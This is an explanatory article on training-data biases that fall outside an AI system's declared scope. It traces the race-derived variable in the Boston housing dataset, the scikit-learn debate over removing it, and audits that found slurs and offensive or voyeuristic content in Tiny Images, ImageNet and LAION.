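# Dataset bias outside an AI system's declared scope, and how documentation and explanations disclose it

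## What it means for a bias to lie outside a system's declared scope

Dataset bias is a systematic skew in the examples from which an AI system learns. Most research on it concerns skews that make a system worse at its job for some of the people it serves. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) describe a well-known case in which three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women as much as 33% of the time. A dataset can also contain biases that are irrelevant to the system's job. For example, a set of pictures used to teach a program to recognise objects may have racial slurs among its labels, yet the program may still recognise chairs and bicycles well. Much less research addresses whether a bias of this kind is an ethical concern and whether anyone has to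 mention it.

In an invented example, a hiker photographs a flower, and an app on her phone gives the Latin name of the species. The company that made the app first pretrained a model, which means the model learned general features from a very large dataset, in this case millions of web photographs and their captions. The company then fine-tuned the model, which means it adapted the model to a particular task using a smaller dataset, in this case pictures that botanists had labelled by species. Some of the web captions contain ethnic slurs. A few of these slurs are part of old folk names for plants, and the rest are in remarks about people in the pictures. The app never shows users the captions, and it is equally accurate for all users.

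The example is realistic. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found ethnic slurs among the labels of Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million pictures that researchers used for object recognition.

### What counts as a bias in the data

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, read 189 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 155 gave no working definition of bias. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, offer a usable one, defining bias as a deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral or legal, and the same thing can deviate from one while conforming to another. For example, in figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers. This is a statistical bias relative to the population, but whether it is also a moral bias depends on further facts and on what the right moral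 baseline is.

One familiar bias in datasets is skewed representation: some groups or places appear too often and others too seldom. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) measures it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_a P_D(a)\,\log\frac{P_D(a)}{P^*(a)},$$

where $P_D(a)$ is the share of group $a$ in the dataset and $P^*(a)$ its share in some reference population. The sum is zero when the shares match and grows as they drift apart. If 90% of the plant photographs came from Europe and North America and 10% from everywhere else, while the app's users were split evenly, it would come to about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). The number depends on which groups one decides to count, and on which population one picks as the reference.

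Labels can also be biased. Police make more arrests in poorer neighbourhoods, for instance, so a program that learns to predict crime from arrest records learns police habits as well as facts about crime. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) simulated this in seven datasets by changing a fraction of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They trained models on the altered data and tested them on unaltered data. Combinations of biased labels and proxies (features that correlate with a protected trait, as a first name does with gender) could do far more damage than underrepresentation, which had less effect than researchers usually assume.

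Spurious correlations are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with it. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes *Waterbirds*, a benchmark made of pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures but only 50% of the test pictures. A program that looked only at the background would therefore score 95% in training and do no better than chance on the test. The plant app would have the same problem if most of its training pictures of poison ivy included a warning sign.

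All of this work takes the system's task as given and studies how the data affect it. Ceccon and colleagues, for example, borrow a definition from the International Organization for Standardization, on which data biases are properties of the data that, if unaddressed, lead to systems that perform better or worse for different groups. The slurs in the plant captions are not a bias on that definition, since the app names flowers equally well for everyone. They do count as a bias on Danks and London's definition, because the captions deviate from a moral standard, roughly that one does not describe people in terms of contempt. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, also hold that the statistical notion does not cover the full range of risks. Only the wider sense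 allows for an out-of-scope bias, which is a bias in the training data that does not concern the task the makers say the system performs.

### Declared scope, and three things that are easy to confuse

The declared scope of a system or dataset is the set of purposes, users and conditions its makers say they intend it for. They can make it as wide or as narrow as they like. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a plant recognition model, which a developer might declare for use worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest.

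Suppose the company declares its app fit for hobbyists who want to name wild plants anywhere in the United States, and unfit for deciding what is safe to eat. Nearly all of the botanists' labelled pictures, however, came from Oregon. The app makes mistakes when hobbyists use it to name plants in Florida, so the bias harms the declared task. Danks and London give a similar example of a self-driving car that is trained on the streets of Pittsburgh and then used throughout the country.

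The slurs are an out-of-scope bias because they do not reduce the app's accuracy in Florida or Oregon. Even the most thorough test of species identification would not reveal them.

A forager might also ignore the warning and eat what the app calls wild carrot. The data may be sound in this case, and the problem is the forager's out-of-scope use of the app. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) calls this "use-case bias" and points out that even a technically accurate model can become unsafe out of context. Danks and London call it "transfer context bias" and concede that one could equally blame the user. Out-of-scope use and out-of-scope bias sound alike, but they call for different responses. A maker can warn people against a use, but a warning to foragers doesn't change the captions in the data.

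None of these boundaries is fixed. A self-driving car trained on American roads will drive badly in Britain, where people keep to the left. Danks and London call this inappropriate use if the car's makers declared it for the United States, but if they declared it for the whole world, the same training data are arguably biased. Similarly, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) argue in *Algorithmic bias* that the same software for predicting which students will do well can be unbiased at one university and biased at another.

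The slurs in the plant app's data can come into scope just as easily. If the company decides to show folk names beneath the Latin ones, the app could display the slurs in the old plant names, and a bias that had nothing to do with the task becomes a defect in the product. If a second company uses the captions to train a program that describes photographs to blind people, the remarks about people in the pictures matter a great deal. Schwartz and colleagues call the reuse of datasets a common practice in machine learning, and warn that it can separate data from the social setting and period in which people created them.

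A company can narrow a system's declared scope as well as widen it. If it learns of the errors in Florida, it can redeclare its app for Oregon, and the bias no longer harms the declared task, at least on paper. Danks and London count narrowing the scope among the legitimate remedies. It does remedy the errors, provided users heed the new scope, but it does nothing about the slurs except perhaps make them easier to ignore.

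### Who has a stake

The app involves several groups of people. The dataset makers, say a university laboratory, gathered the photographs, and the developers are the company that trained the model. Deployers are the organisations that put the system to use, such as a county office that gives the app to its weed inspectors. The users are the inspectors and the hikers. Other people are involved without having chosen to be. They include people judged using the system, such as a landowner whom the county fines because the app reported a banned weed, and people depicted in the data, such as a woman whose holiday photograph appears in the pretraining data with a slur in its caption.

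Gebru and colleagues write mainly for people who make datasets and people who build with them, though they expect documentation to help individuals in the data and affected communities too. People further from a dataset's creation are much less likely to know about its biases. A developer may have read the captions in an image dataset, for example, while a person pictured in it may not know the dataset exists. Danks and London note that developers often keep their exact training data to themselves, so someone using a system for its intended purpose may not know that the data were biased.

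### Four grounds for concern

Why should a bias that costs the declared task nothing trouble anyone? There are four main grounds:

1. The bias may carry over into the system's behaviour, even after fine-tuning for a task that seems unrelated to it.
2. Someone may reuse the data, or the model, for a purpose to which the bias does matter.
3. The data may wrong the people in them whatever the model does, as when a stranger's photograph sits above a slur.
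4. Continued use may make the bias seem normal, so that the makers of the next dataset see nothing to check.

These do not all need the same kind of support. Carry-over has to be tested by experiment, and the results may differ between systems. Gebru and colleagues compare the spread of a dataset's biases through a machine-learning system to the effects of a faulty capacitor in a circuit, but their examples involve biases that are relevant to the task. The claim that a dataset will be reused is a prediction, which is fairly safe for a popular public dataset and much less so for one that a company keeps on its own servers.

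Showing that a dataset wrongs the people it depicts requires no experiment or forecast. Ghosh and Wilson distinguish harms that withhold a resource or opportunity from harms that depict people unfairly, and a slur in a caption can be the second kind even if no app ever repeats it. Prabhu and Birhane go further and compare models that learn from tainted data to jewellery made with blood diamonds. In their view, the taint comes from how others obtained the material, and it extends even to programs that generate art, which seem to be among the lowest-risk software. *Tiny Images, Outsized Biases* quotes a statement in which the makers of Tiny Images complained that derogatory terms alienate "an important part of our community". This objection is to the dataset itself and would hold even if every model trained on it worked flawlessly.

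Normalisation has the least support. Prabhu and Birhane argue that ImageNet, one of the most influential image datasets, created a culture in which researchers saw other people's photographs as free raw material. Their claim is about consent, so extending it to slurs is a guess, though not an implausible one.

### The case for holding makers only to the declared purpose

Many developers would reply that bias is relative to a use, so a maker answers only for the use it declared. This view has considerable merit. In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) consider American loan records from 1931 to 2023 that reflect discrimination against non-white and female borrowers. They recommend first asking what the data are for. The bias is acceptable if the purpose is to represent the past accurately, but it may not be if the purpose is to predict who will repay a loan. By the same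 reasoning, a historian of prejudice would want the plant captions left unchanged.

Demanding clean data also has drawbacks. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that dataset makers cannot foresee every use or misuse, and a company held responsible for all of them might never release anything. Deleting offensive content can itself do harm. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) cites C4, a collection of web text whose makers removed documents containing "bad words". The filter was more likely to remove text in African American and Hispanic English, and text with some words for LGBTQ+ identities. If the plant company filtered its captions the same way, it might skew them further without making its system any better at naming flowers.

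*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* argues that calling an algorithm biased, in policy or advocacy, is often a demand that somebody repair it, compensate its victims or restrict its use, and that moral demands of this kind require public justification. A declared purpose helps make such demands fair to the maker, because it at least gives the maker and the critics the same standard.

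This view does not require believing that algorithms are neutral tools, which only their users can make good or bad. Fazelpour and Danks reject that belief because an algorithm embodies the importance of the decisions it makes possible and promotes whatever its makers chose to optimise. A defender of the declared purpose can agree with them and still point out that the plant company optimised for flowers.

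The argument depends on moving from the claim that bias is relative to a standard to the claim that it is relative to a use. Danks and London defend the first claim. They say that the intended use sometimes determines the standard, but they also allow for moral and legal standards, and their account doesn't make all of those depend on a product's purpose. A norm against labelling strangers with slurs, for example, seems not to depend on it. The appeal to purpose therefore answers the worry about reuse fairly well, because the second company made its own choices. It answers the worry about carry-over well only if the first company has checked for it, and it gives very little answer to the woman in the photograph.

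A developer with no duty to fix a bias may still have a duty to disclose it. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) takes roughly this position on flaws in training data, including bias, and says developers should prominently disclose to users any flaws they cannot completely fix. Datasheets and model cards are two kinds of document for doing this. A datasheet answers questions about why and how people made a dataset, what it contains and how others should use it. A model card briefly states a model's intended uses, test results, training data and limitations.

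Developers can also offer explanations. A post hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's output after the model has produced it. A program computes this explanation, for example by scoring how much each part of the hiker's photograph contributed to the answer. A training-data explanation describes the training data in language meant for people who use the system or are judged by it.

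## The Boston housing data: a race variable in a teaching dataset

The Boston housing dataset lists the median home value and thirteen other variables for 506 neighbourhoods in and around Boston. For decades, students have used it to practise regression, which means fitting an equation that predicts one variable, usually the home value, from the others. One of the thirteen variables is calculated from the share of residents who were Black. Students discard their equations after the lesson, so the dataset is a good test of whether a bias can matter when nobody acts on the predictions.

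### A control variable in a study of clean air

In *Hedonic Housing Prices and the Demand for Clean Air*, Harrison and Rubinfeld (1978) used housing prices to estimate what people would pay for cleaner air, which isn't sold directly. If two homes differ only in air pollution, the difference in their prices should show what buyers will pay to avoid it. They fitted an equation relating home values in 1970 census tracts (small areas used for statistics) to nitrogen oxides and twelve other variables. For an average tract, an increase of one part per hundred million in nitrogen oxides went with a $1,613 fall in the median home value.

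The other variables were controls. Polluted tracts differ from clean ones in many ways that affect prices, and if an equation omits those differences, their effects will be wrongly attributed to pollution. When Harrison and Rubinfeld dropped the variable for "lower status" residents, their estimate of the yearly benefit of car emission controls rose from $83 to $105 per household. Race was a plausible control for the same reason. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024), which reanalyses the data, includes the race variable only to adjust for how past racism might distort the estimated effect of pollution, and acknowledges that the variable would be a problem in a model that set prices.

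Harrison and Rubinfeld did not use the Black share as it stood. They expected home values to fall as the share rose from low to moderate levels, if white people regarded Black people as undesirable neighbours. At very high levels they expected "market discrimination" to push values up again, presumably because Black families shut out of white areas had to compete for the homes that were left. They therefore used a parabola with its lowest point at 63%. In the version that later circulated, the variable is

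$$B = 1000\,(B_k - 0.63)^2,$$

where the documentation describes $B_k$ as the Black share of a town's population.

A town with no Black residents has a B of 396.9. If the town is 26% Black, B is 1000 × (−0.37)², or 136.9. If everyone in the town is Black, B is 1000 × 0.37², which is also 136.9. A student who sees 136.9 in the table cannot tell which kind of town it is, and every value between 0 and 136.9 likewise has two possible shares. Above 136.9 only one share is possible, because the other solution to the formula would be more than 100%.

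The fitted equation predicts the logarithm of the home value, and its squared term (without the factor of 1000) has a coefficient of 0.36. The equation therefore puts home values about 15% higher in a tract with no Black residents, and about 5% higher in one where everyone is Black, than in an otherwise identical tract that is 63% Black. The coefficient is statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that values rise once the Black share passes 63%. If few tracts were mostly Black, the decline in values below 63% could make the coefficient significant almost by itself.

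### How the study became an exercise

*Revisiting the Boston data set* (Bivand, 2017) traces the data's popularity to a 1980 book on regression by Belsley and colleagues and to StatLib, an online archive. The original paper has almost 400 journal citations, mostly from analysts trying out estimation methods rather than from environmental or urban economists. The data on clean air isn't very good, because the pollution figures came from a model with much larger zones, so neighbouring tracts often have identical values. When Bivand refitted the equation to 96 approximate zones and accounted for neighbouring zones, the estimated willingness to pay for clean air was about three times Harrison and Rubinfeld's estimate.

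Most later users had no reason to care about this. The University of Toronto's *The Boston Housing Dataset*, a documentation page for people comparing learning methods, lists two tasks for the data, predicting the nitrogen oxide level and predicting the median home value, and leaves out the original question about willingness to pay. scikit-learn, a popular free machine-learning library, later let users load the table with a single command, `load_boston`.

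Whether B is an out-of-scope bias depends on which purpose one takes as declared. It is in scope for a program that prices homes, since it is one of the inputs. But most teachers were using the data to teach regression, and B is out of scope for that purpose because almost any column of numbers would do as well.

### The dispute at scikit-learn

In *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset*, a thread on scikit-learn's mailing list, Reina (2017) called the race variable "incredibly racist" and asked the developers to switch to data from Ames, Iowa. The Ames data had more than five times as many examples and over seven times as many features as the Boston data.

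Andreas Mueller, one of the developers, replied that too many tutorials relied on the Boston data, and that the project tries to keep old examples working for as long as possible. Raschka added that many other projects used it in their automated tests, and suggested changing the official examples first. Nunez-Iglesias, who worked on a related image-processing library, thought the argument about tutorials was extremely weak, because tutorials teach general principles and their authors can change the data without losing the lesson. His library had already dropped "Lena", a photograph from *Playboy* that researchers had long used as a test image.

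Other people defended the variable itself. Rodriguez, a neurophysiology lecturer who joined the list to give her view as a Black woman, saw nothing racist in counting how many Black people live somewhere. She asked how anyone could study the distribution of wealth, or racism, without such counts. A participant from the financial industry said his firm needed data on race to check its models for discrimination. Reina had already argued, in reply to Mueller, that the study of racism should be left to people who study it and kept out of toy datasets for teaching "a completely unrelated matter like regression".

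Reina concluded that a variable unrelated to the lesson should not be in the dataset. This is an unusual use of the appeal to purpose, because a developer might instead argue that a bias unrelated to the task does no harm and can stay.

Varoquaux, another developer, settled the matter for the time being when he wrote, "No the Boston data will not go." He wrote that all data about society reveal its inequalities, and that refusing to work with such data hides the problems instead of fixing them.

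These are good reasons to keep a count of Black residents, but B is a parabolic function of their share of the population. The thread hardly discussed this, though it makes B poorly suited to the uses its defenders had in mind. Someone checking a model for racial bias would want to know which towns are mostly Black, but B has the same value for a town that is 26% Black and one that is entirely Black. The circulated data do not include the original share.

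According to Fairlearn's documentation, a new complaint about the dataset came in January 2020. By October, volunteers had removed the dataset from scikit-learn's examples and tests, and the developers had to decide what to do with the loader. Olivier Grisel, who announced the change, leaned towards keeping it and educating users about the problem. Nunez-Iglesias (2020), in *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, liked the idea but wanted the message to appear when people ran the code, not only in the documentation. Adrin Jalali predicted that most people would ignore a warning, but that removing the loader would force them to change their code, and many would paste in whatever alternative the developers offered.

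The developers did both. In version 1.0, they added a warning and announced that they would remove the loader in version 1.2. Since version 1.2, anyone who tries to import it gets an error message that explains the ethical problem. The removal broke at least one other package, the kind of damage Raschka had feared.

### What the warning disclosed, and to whom

The full warning in scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.load_boston* names the variable. According to the warning, the dataset's creators assumed that "racial self-segregation" raised house prices but did not adequately show this. The warning strongly discourages using the data except to study or teach ethical issues, and it includes code for loading California or Ames house prices instead.

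The warning also gets the assumption partly wrong. "Self-segregation" suggests that Black residents chose to live apart, whereas Harrison and Rubinfeld wrote about white prejudice and discrimination in the market. The difference matters for judging the variable, because a study that controls for discrimination is much easier to defend than one that treats segregation as a benefit. The warning mentions the study of air quality but doesn't explain why such a study might control for race.

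The warning appeared when code called the loader, so programmers were the people most likely to see it. A student looking at a chart in a lecture would not have seen it, nor would someone living in one of the tracts. Programmers could also turn the warning off, and the documentation includes an example of how to do so, next to a comment that you should probably not use the dataset. Some teachers passed the warning on. Calmcode's *scikit learn*, an online course, used the data in a tutorial and then told learners about the ethical concerns and the planned removal.

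The usual descriptions of the dataset gave the variable's formula, and an attentive reader could tell that something was odd. *DCA-Bench* (2024), which tests whether AI agents can find faults in datasets, includes a complaint from a user of the data-sharing site Kaggle who had read the formula there and noticed that the table featured no other race. Most readers had no explanation of why the formula was included until the warning gave a slightly inaccurate one decades later.

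### Keeping the data as a lesson

Fairlearn, a free toolkit for finding and reducing unfairness in machine-learning models, added the dataset while scikit-learn was phasing it out. Its loader also shows a warning unless the user turns it off. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* explains the history of the variables and strongly discourages using them for prediction or for comparing models. According to the article, Harrison and Rubinfeld gave no basis for the 63% threshold and no evidence that the relationship was parabolic. The article acknowledges that such variables might make sense in a study of causes. But a predictive model will learn and reproduce whatever patterns of racism are in the data, and its score will partly reflect how well it does so.

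Fairlearn also warns that deleting B is not enough, because other columns can stand in for it. Its main example is the percentage of "lower status" residents. The warning is fair, although Harrison and Rubinfeld's correlations suggest that no single column is a very good substitute. The Black share had a correlation of 0.31 with lower status, 0.41 with the property tax rate and 0.43 with access to highways. A model that combines these columns could estimate the Black share more accurately than any one of them alone.

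The dataset can be a good lesson only if the teacher understands B, and two works that look for racial bias misread it. *Boston Housing and fairness assessment* (Guo, 2025), a teaching exercise from Carnegie Mellon University, has students split the towns at a B of 136.9. It says the original authors claimed that B starts to lower prices at that value, but their equation gives higher prices as B rises throughout its range. Towns above 136.9 are the ones less than 26% Black. *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression* (2025) presents a tool for finding bias, which flags a rule involving B as a sign of racial discrimination. The paper describes B as the proportion of Black residents, but B falls as that proportion rises, up to 63%.

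### Still in use

Keras, another popular machine-learning library, still provides the Boston data, with a milder warning that B "may appear to assume" that self-segregation influences prices. Keras also offers a 600-row table as an approximate replacement in its *California Housing price regression dataset*. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that datasets often stay in use after their makers or distributors have deprecated them, even in peer-reviewed papers.

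Some researchers now handle the variable with care. *The Morgan-Pitman Test of Equality of Variances* (2025) used the dataset to compare models but left out B as controversial and mentioned scikit-learn's decision in a footnote. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) used the data as a case study in testing for unfairness, a use close to the one scikit-learn's warning permits.

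Other papers use the dataset as an ordinary benchmark. *ParamBoost* (2026) introduces it as a set of median house prices, and *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) as one of four standard regression datasets. Both list thirteen features, the full set, which includes B. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) uses it as one of nine benchmarks. *LAIR-Net* (2026) calls it a "legacy dataset" and says it is included because it belongs to a fixed collection of tests.

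*Helix* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have largely stopped using the original dataset for ethical reasons, but still uses it as a task for an AI system that learns to solve scientific problems. The system's reward rises as the error of its price predictions falls, so if B helps to predict prices, using B increases the reward.

### Does routine use make a bias seem normal?

None of these papers uses the data to price actual houses, so the case against such uses rests largely on the claim that familiarity makes a bias seem normal. Nunez-Iglesias came close to making this argument in 2017. He observed that none of scikit-learn's tutorials mentioned the race variable, and that the description of the data treated it as a natural thing to measure for predicting house prices. A student might therefore see B as just one of thirteen columns, get a slightly better score by including it, and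 never hear anyone object. Years later, the same person might choose the inputs for a model that approves mortgages. Varoquaux, who wanted to keep the data, agreed that misuse of such data can lead people to accept inequalities as facts of life.

No experiment seems to have tested this on students. The nearest evidence is *Integrating data science ethics into an undergraduate major* (2020), which describes a class where students sort raw answers about race into categories themselves. The paper suggests that the students may have used ready-made race variables before without thinking much about them. This is a guess by experienced teachers about race variables in general.

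The dataset's long use as a benchmark is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. Researchers may reuse a standard set of tests only to compare their results with earlier ones, as *LAIR-Net* does, and may have no opinion about the columns. Workplace checks may also correct bad habits learned in the classroom. The participant from the financial industry described several layers of checks that his firm uses to keep its models free of bias against protected groups.

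Jacob Schreiber, another participant in the 2017 thread, thought the effect could be the opposite, since a questionable variable in a toy dataset lets beginners encounter the problem before the stakes are high. That is plausible when a teacher points the variable out, but scikit-learn's own tutorials did not point it out. The worry about normalisation is reasonable when the dataset is used without comment, but much weaker for a lesson like Fairlearn's. A researcher could test it by giving two classes the same exercise, explaining B to only one of them, and later asking both to choose inputs for a lending model.

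Nunez-Iglesias also thought that a Black student would be taken aback just by reading the description of the dataset, whatever anyone went on to build with it. Rodriguez's message is some evidence against this, since she did not mind the counting at all. But she did not discuss the formula or the assumption about undesirable neighbours behind it.

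## Audits of Tiny Images, ImageNet and LAION

Anyone can read the column names of the Boston housing data in a minute, but an image dataset may hold millions or billions of pictures, most of which its makers may never have looked at. Much of what researchers know about the biases in such collections comes from audits, systematic examinations of a dataset's contents, often by people who did not build it. Some of the best-known audits cover Tiny Images and ImageNet, which researchers built for object recognition, and the LAION datasets, which pair web images with captions.

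### Category names from a dictionary

In *Tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman set out to explore a very large number of pictures of only 32 × 32 pixels, a size at which people can still make out objects and scenes. They took 70,399 nouns from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning, gathered pictures with image search engines, and loosely labelled each picture with one of the nouns.

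WordNet groups synonyms together and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table is a kind of table and a beekeeper is a kind of person. The groups under "person" include insults, among them racial and sexual slurs. A dictionary has good reason to include these words, since readers may need to know what they mean. But the automated procedure used to build Tiny Images searched for slurs as it did for other words, downloaded the pictures that search engines returned, and labeled them with the slurs. Nobody had to choose the words or look at the pictures. Torralba told The Register that his laboratory at MIT had not known about the offensive labels and clearly should have screened them by hand.

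When the ImageNet team built the dataset in 2009, they tried to keep out offensive categories by dropping every WordNet group whose definition included "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a review by members of the team, reports that some offensive categories still got through, because the filter could catch only the words that WordNet's editors had marked.

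ImageNet's makers also paid crowd workers to check the pictures. The workers saw the name and definition of a category, such as Burmese cat, and clicked on the candidate pictures that showed it. This made the labels more accurate, but it did not test whether a category should be applied to anyone, so workers given an insult as a category were still asked to pick out the people they thought it described.

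### The audit of 2020

Prabhu and Birhane examined the category names in Tiny Images and counted the pictures under some of the offensive ones. Nine derogatory terms each labelled more than a thousand pictures, according to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist sexist vulgar labels*. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 million tiny images data set due to racist and offensive content* reported nearly 2,000 pictures under the N-word, labels such as "rape suspect" and "child molester", and photographs taken up women's skirts.

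Nine thousand pictures would be about one in every 8,800 in Tiny Images. Errors that rare would hardly show in a test of how well a program recognises chairs, so the dataset is a direct example of out-of-scope bias.

In ImageNet, Prabhu and Birhane looked for people in the widely used subset of 1,000 categories, almost none of which describe people. They ran existing programs that detect faces, guess age and gender, and score images for sexual content. The programs detected people in 83,436 images, and estimates of the number of individuals ranged from 101,070 to 132,201. Prabhu and Birhane then used the scores to pick five categories to inspect by hand, all of them swimwear, underwear or miniskirts. They confirmed that 62 images in those categories were pornographic or voyeuristic, or showed exposed private parts.

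The count of 62 images is a minimum, because the hand search covered only the places the programs flagged. The programs have faults, and Prabhu and Birhane call guessing gender from appearance scientifically flawed. But people looked at the 62 images, so those findings don't depend on the programs' guesses. With a commercial face search engine, the auditors could easily identify women in such pictures by name, including teachers, medical professionals and professors. They told the dataset's curators and withheld further details to avoid exposing the women again.

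Prabhu and Birhane had recommended removing the offensive categories from Tiny Images. After The Register asked about the dataset, MIT went further, permanently taking the whole collection offline and asking researchers to delete their copies. In a statement reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), MIT explained that the 80 million images were so small that people had difficulty recognising them, so even manual inspection could not guarantee the removal of every offensive one. This was a good reason to withdraw the images, but it would have been a weak reason to leave the labels unchecked, because anyone can search a list of nouns for slurs in an afternoon.

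By then Tiny Images had been public for over a decade. Biderman and Scheirer (2020), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, note that more than 1,700 papers had cited it. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small datasets that researchers constantly use to test methods, also derive from it. The makers of CIFAR-10 relabelled its pictures, so it did not inherit the slurs, but the pictures still came from the web without anyone's consent.

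### ImageNet's person categories

The full ImageNet has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 are kinds of people. Yang and colleagues had twelve graduate students from four countries read the person categories and flag any that might be unsafe. The students flagged 1,593 categories containing 600,040 images, slightly more than half of the images filed under "person".

The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that 438 of the 1,593 categories are offensive in any context and 1,155 are "sensitive", meaning they may offend if applied wrongly. The sensitive categories, such as "orphan", "theist" and "Zen Buddhist", are not insults, but a program that labels strangers in photographs as orphans has no basis for doing so. Yang and colleagues asked students for a yes or no on each category and told them to flag anything doubtful, so the total is the number of categories a cautious group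 would rather exclude. They acknowledge that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time.

To check whether the remaining 1,239 categories were things people can see, the team then had crowd workers rate how easily each brought an image to mind, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 158 scored 4 or more. Search engines hide the fact that a category is hard to picture by returning the most distinctive images. For example, nobody can reliably tell from a photograph that a person is Bahamian, but a search for Bahamians may return people in traditional costume, and a program trained on those pictures learns to recognize the costume.

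Here the bias may also reduce accuracy on the declared task. When Yang and colleagues trained a program on 143 of the person categories they had judged safe, it was right 63.8% of the time on the easily pictured categories and 53.0% of the time on the others. The link between accuracy and how easily a category is pictured was weak, though, and there were exceptions. The program recognised the category "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, with 89% accuracy because the pictures were full of ancient artefacts, so high accuracy can be a sign that a category makes no sense.

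In March 2021, the ImageNet team announced the removal of 2,702 person categories from the full dataset, leaving 130 (ImageNet, 2021). The 1,000-category subset did not change, because only three of its categories are people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Researchers who mention ImageNet usually mean this subset, and most of them have never trained a model on the offensive labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, describe its continued broad use and list quite different faults. They estimate, for instance, that nearly a quarter of the pictures labelled "tiger cat" show tigers. Such mislabelling affects the declared task, and routine work to improve the benchmark uncovers it.

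The subset contains people who happen to be in the frame, including the women in the voyeuristic pictures. The ImageNet team later marked the faces and released a version that blurs them. Blurring protects the bystanders to some extent and reduces accuracy only marginally, so a developer who trains only on objects has a weak excuse for keeping the faces.

The clean-up also failed to reach everyone who used the full dataset. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 flagged categories, including "orphan" and "mamma's boy", in a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) point out in *Multimodal datasets* that Google was still using the unfiltered ImageNet for new models that year, and that the organisers of a well-known image recognition contest explicitly allowed entrants to pretrain on it.

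### How CLIP chose LAION's pictures

LAION, a non-profit organisation, built its datasets without a list of categories. It collected images and their alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Alt text is the description that a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. LAION-400M, released in 2021, has about 414 million image-text pairs. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) presents its successor, which has 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text.

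Much alt text has little to do with the picture, so LAION needed a way to choose. It used CLIP, a model from the company OpenAI that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers $u$ and the text into a list $v$ of the same length, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A higher score means a better match. LAION-400M includes only pairs that scored at least 0.3. For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other languages. This step still removed about 90% of roughly 50 billion images.

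The procedure measures only how well a caption matches its image, so an abusive caption passes if CLIP scores it as a good match. CLIP's own biases can make this worse. Birhane and colleagues tested it on a portrait of the American astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. One that called her an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, and one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION-400M's threshold would exclude the accurate caption and keep the sexist one. A false caption about Barack Obama's birthplace also passed the threshold, while a factual one did not.

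These captions show that the selection was not neutral, but the auditors made them up, so they don't show how often such swaps happened in the real data. OpenAI's documentation for CLIP had put any deployed use out of scope, and Birhane and colleagues suggest that selecting data for a dataset may have been a deployed use. LAION's use of CLIP was therefore arguably out of scope, and it put CLIP's biases into a new dataset.

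### What the audits of LAION found

The first audit began with LAION's public search page. In September 2021, Birhane and colleagues searched for harmless words such as "Asian", "aunty" and "Latina" and got pornographic pictures. The search page ran on CLIP, so the fault could have been in the search rather than the data. To check, they downloaded the captions and web addresses of all 414 million pairs. They then counted how many pairs with a given word in the caption also included a term from a short list of sexual terms. These made up 34.1% of the 34,516 pairs with "desi" (a word for people and things from South Asia), 28.2% of the 37,769 with "Latina", and 16.4% of the 16,766 with "nun".

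These percentages may be too high. The list included "hot", which a simple text search also finds in "photo" and "hotel", both common in web addresses. LAION's own tag rated 9,327 of the 11,782 suspect "desi" pairs as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues take this as evidence that the tag was unreliable, but some of those pairs may have been wedding photos. The pornographic search results leave little doubt that there was a serious problem, but the text search is a poor guide to its size.

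Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, measured hateful text more carefully. They sampled 100,000 captions from each file in LAION-400M and the English part of LAION-5B, for totals of 3.2 million and 12.8 million. They then ran the captions through pysentimiento, a free program that gives each text separate probabilities of being hateful, of targeting a particular person or group, and of being aggressive. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flagged 0.298% of the captions from LAION-400M and 0.344% of those from LAION-5B. At that rate, the English part of LAION-5B would contain about 8 million flagged captions.

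According to the abstract, hateful content rose by nearly 12%. This cautious figure compares the lowest plausible rate for the large dataset with the highest plausible rate for the small one. The central estimates differ by about 15%. Both figures are relative increases in a rate well under 1%. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment (2026)* says that descriptions in these datasets "often" contain hate speech, which is misleading about the proportion, even though the absolute number is large.

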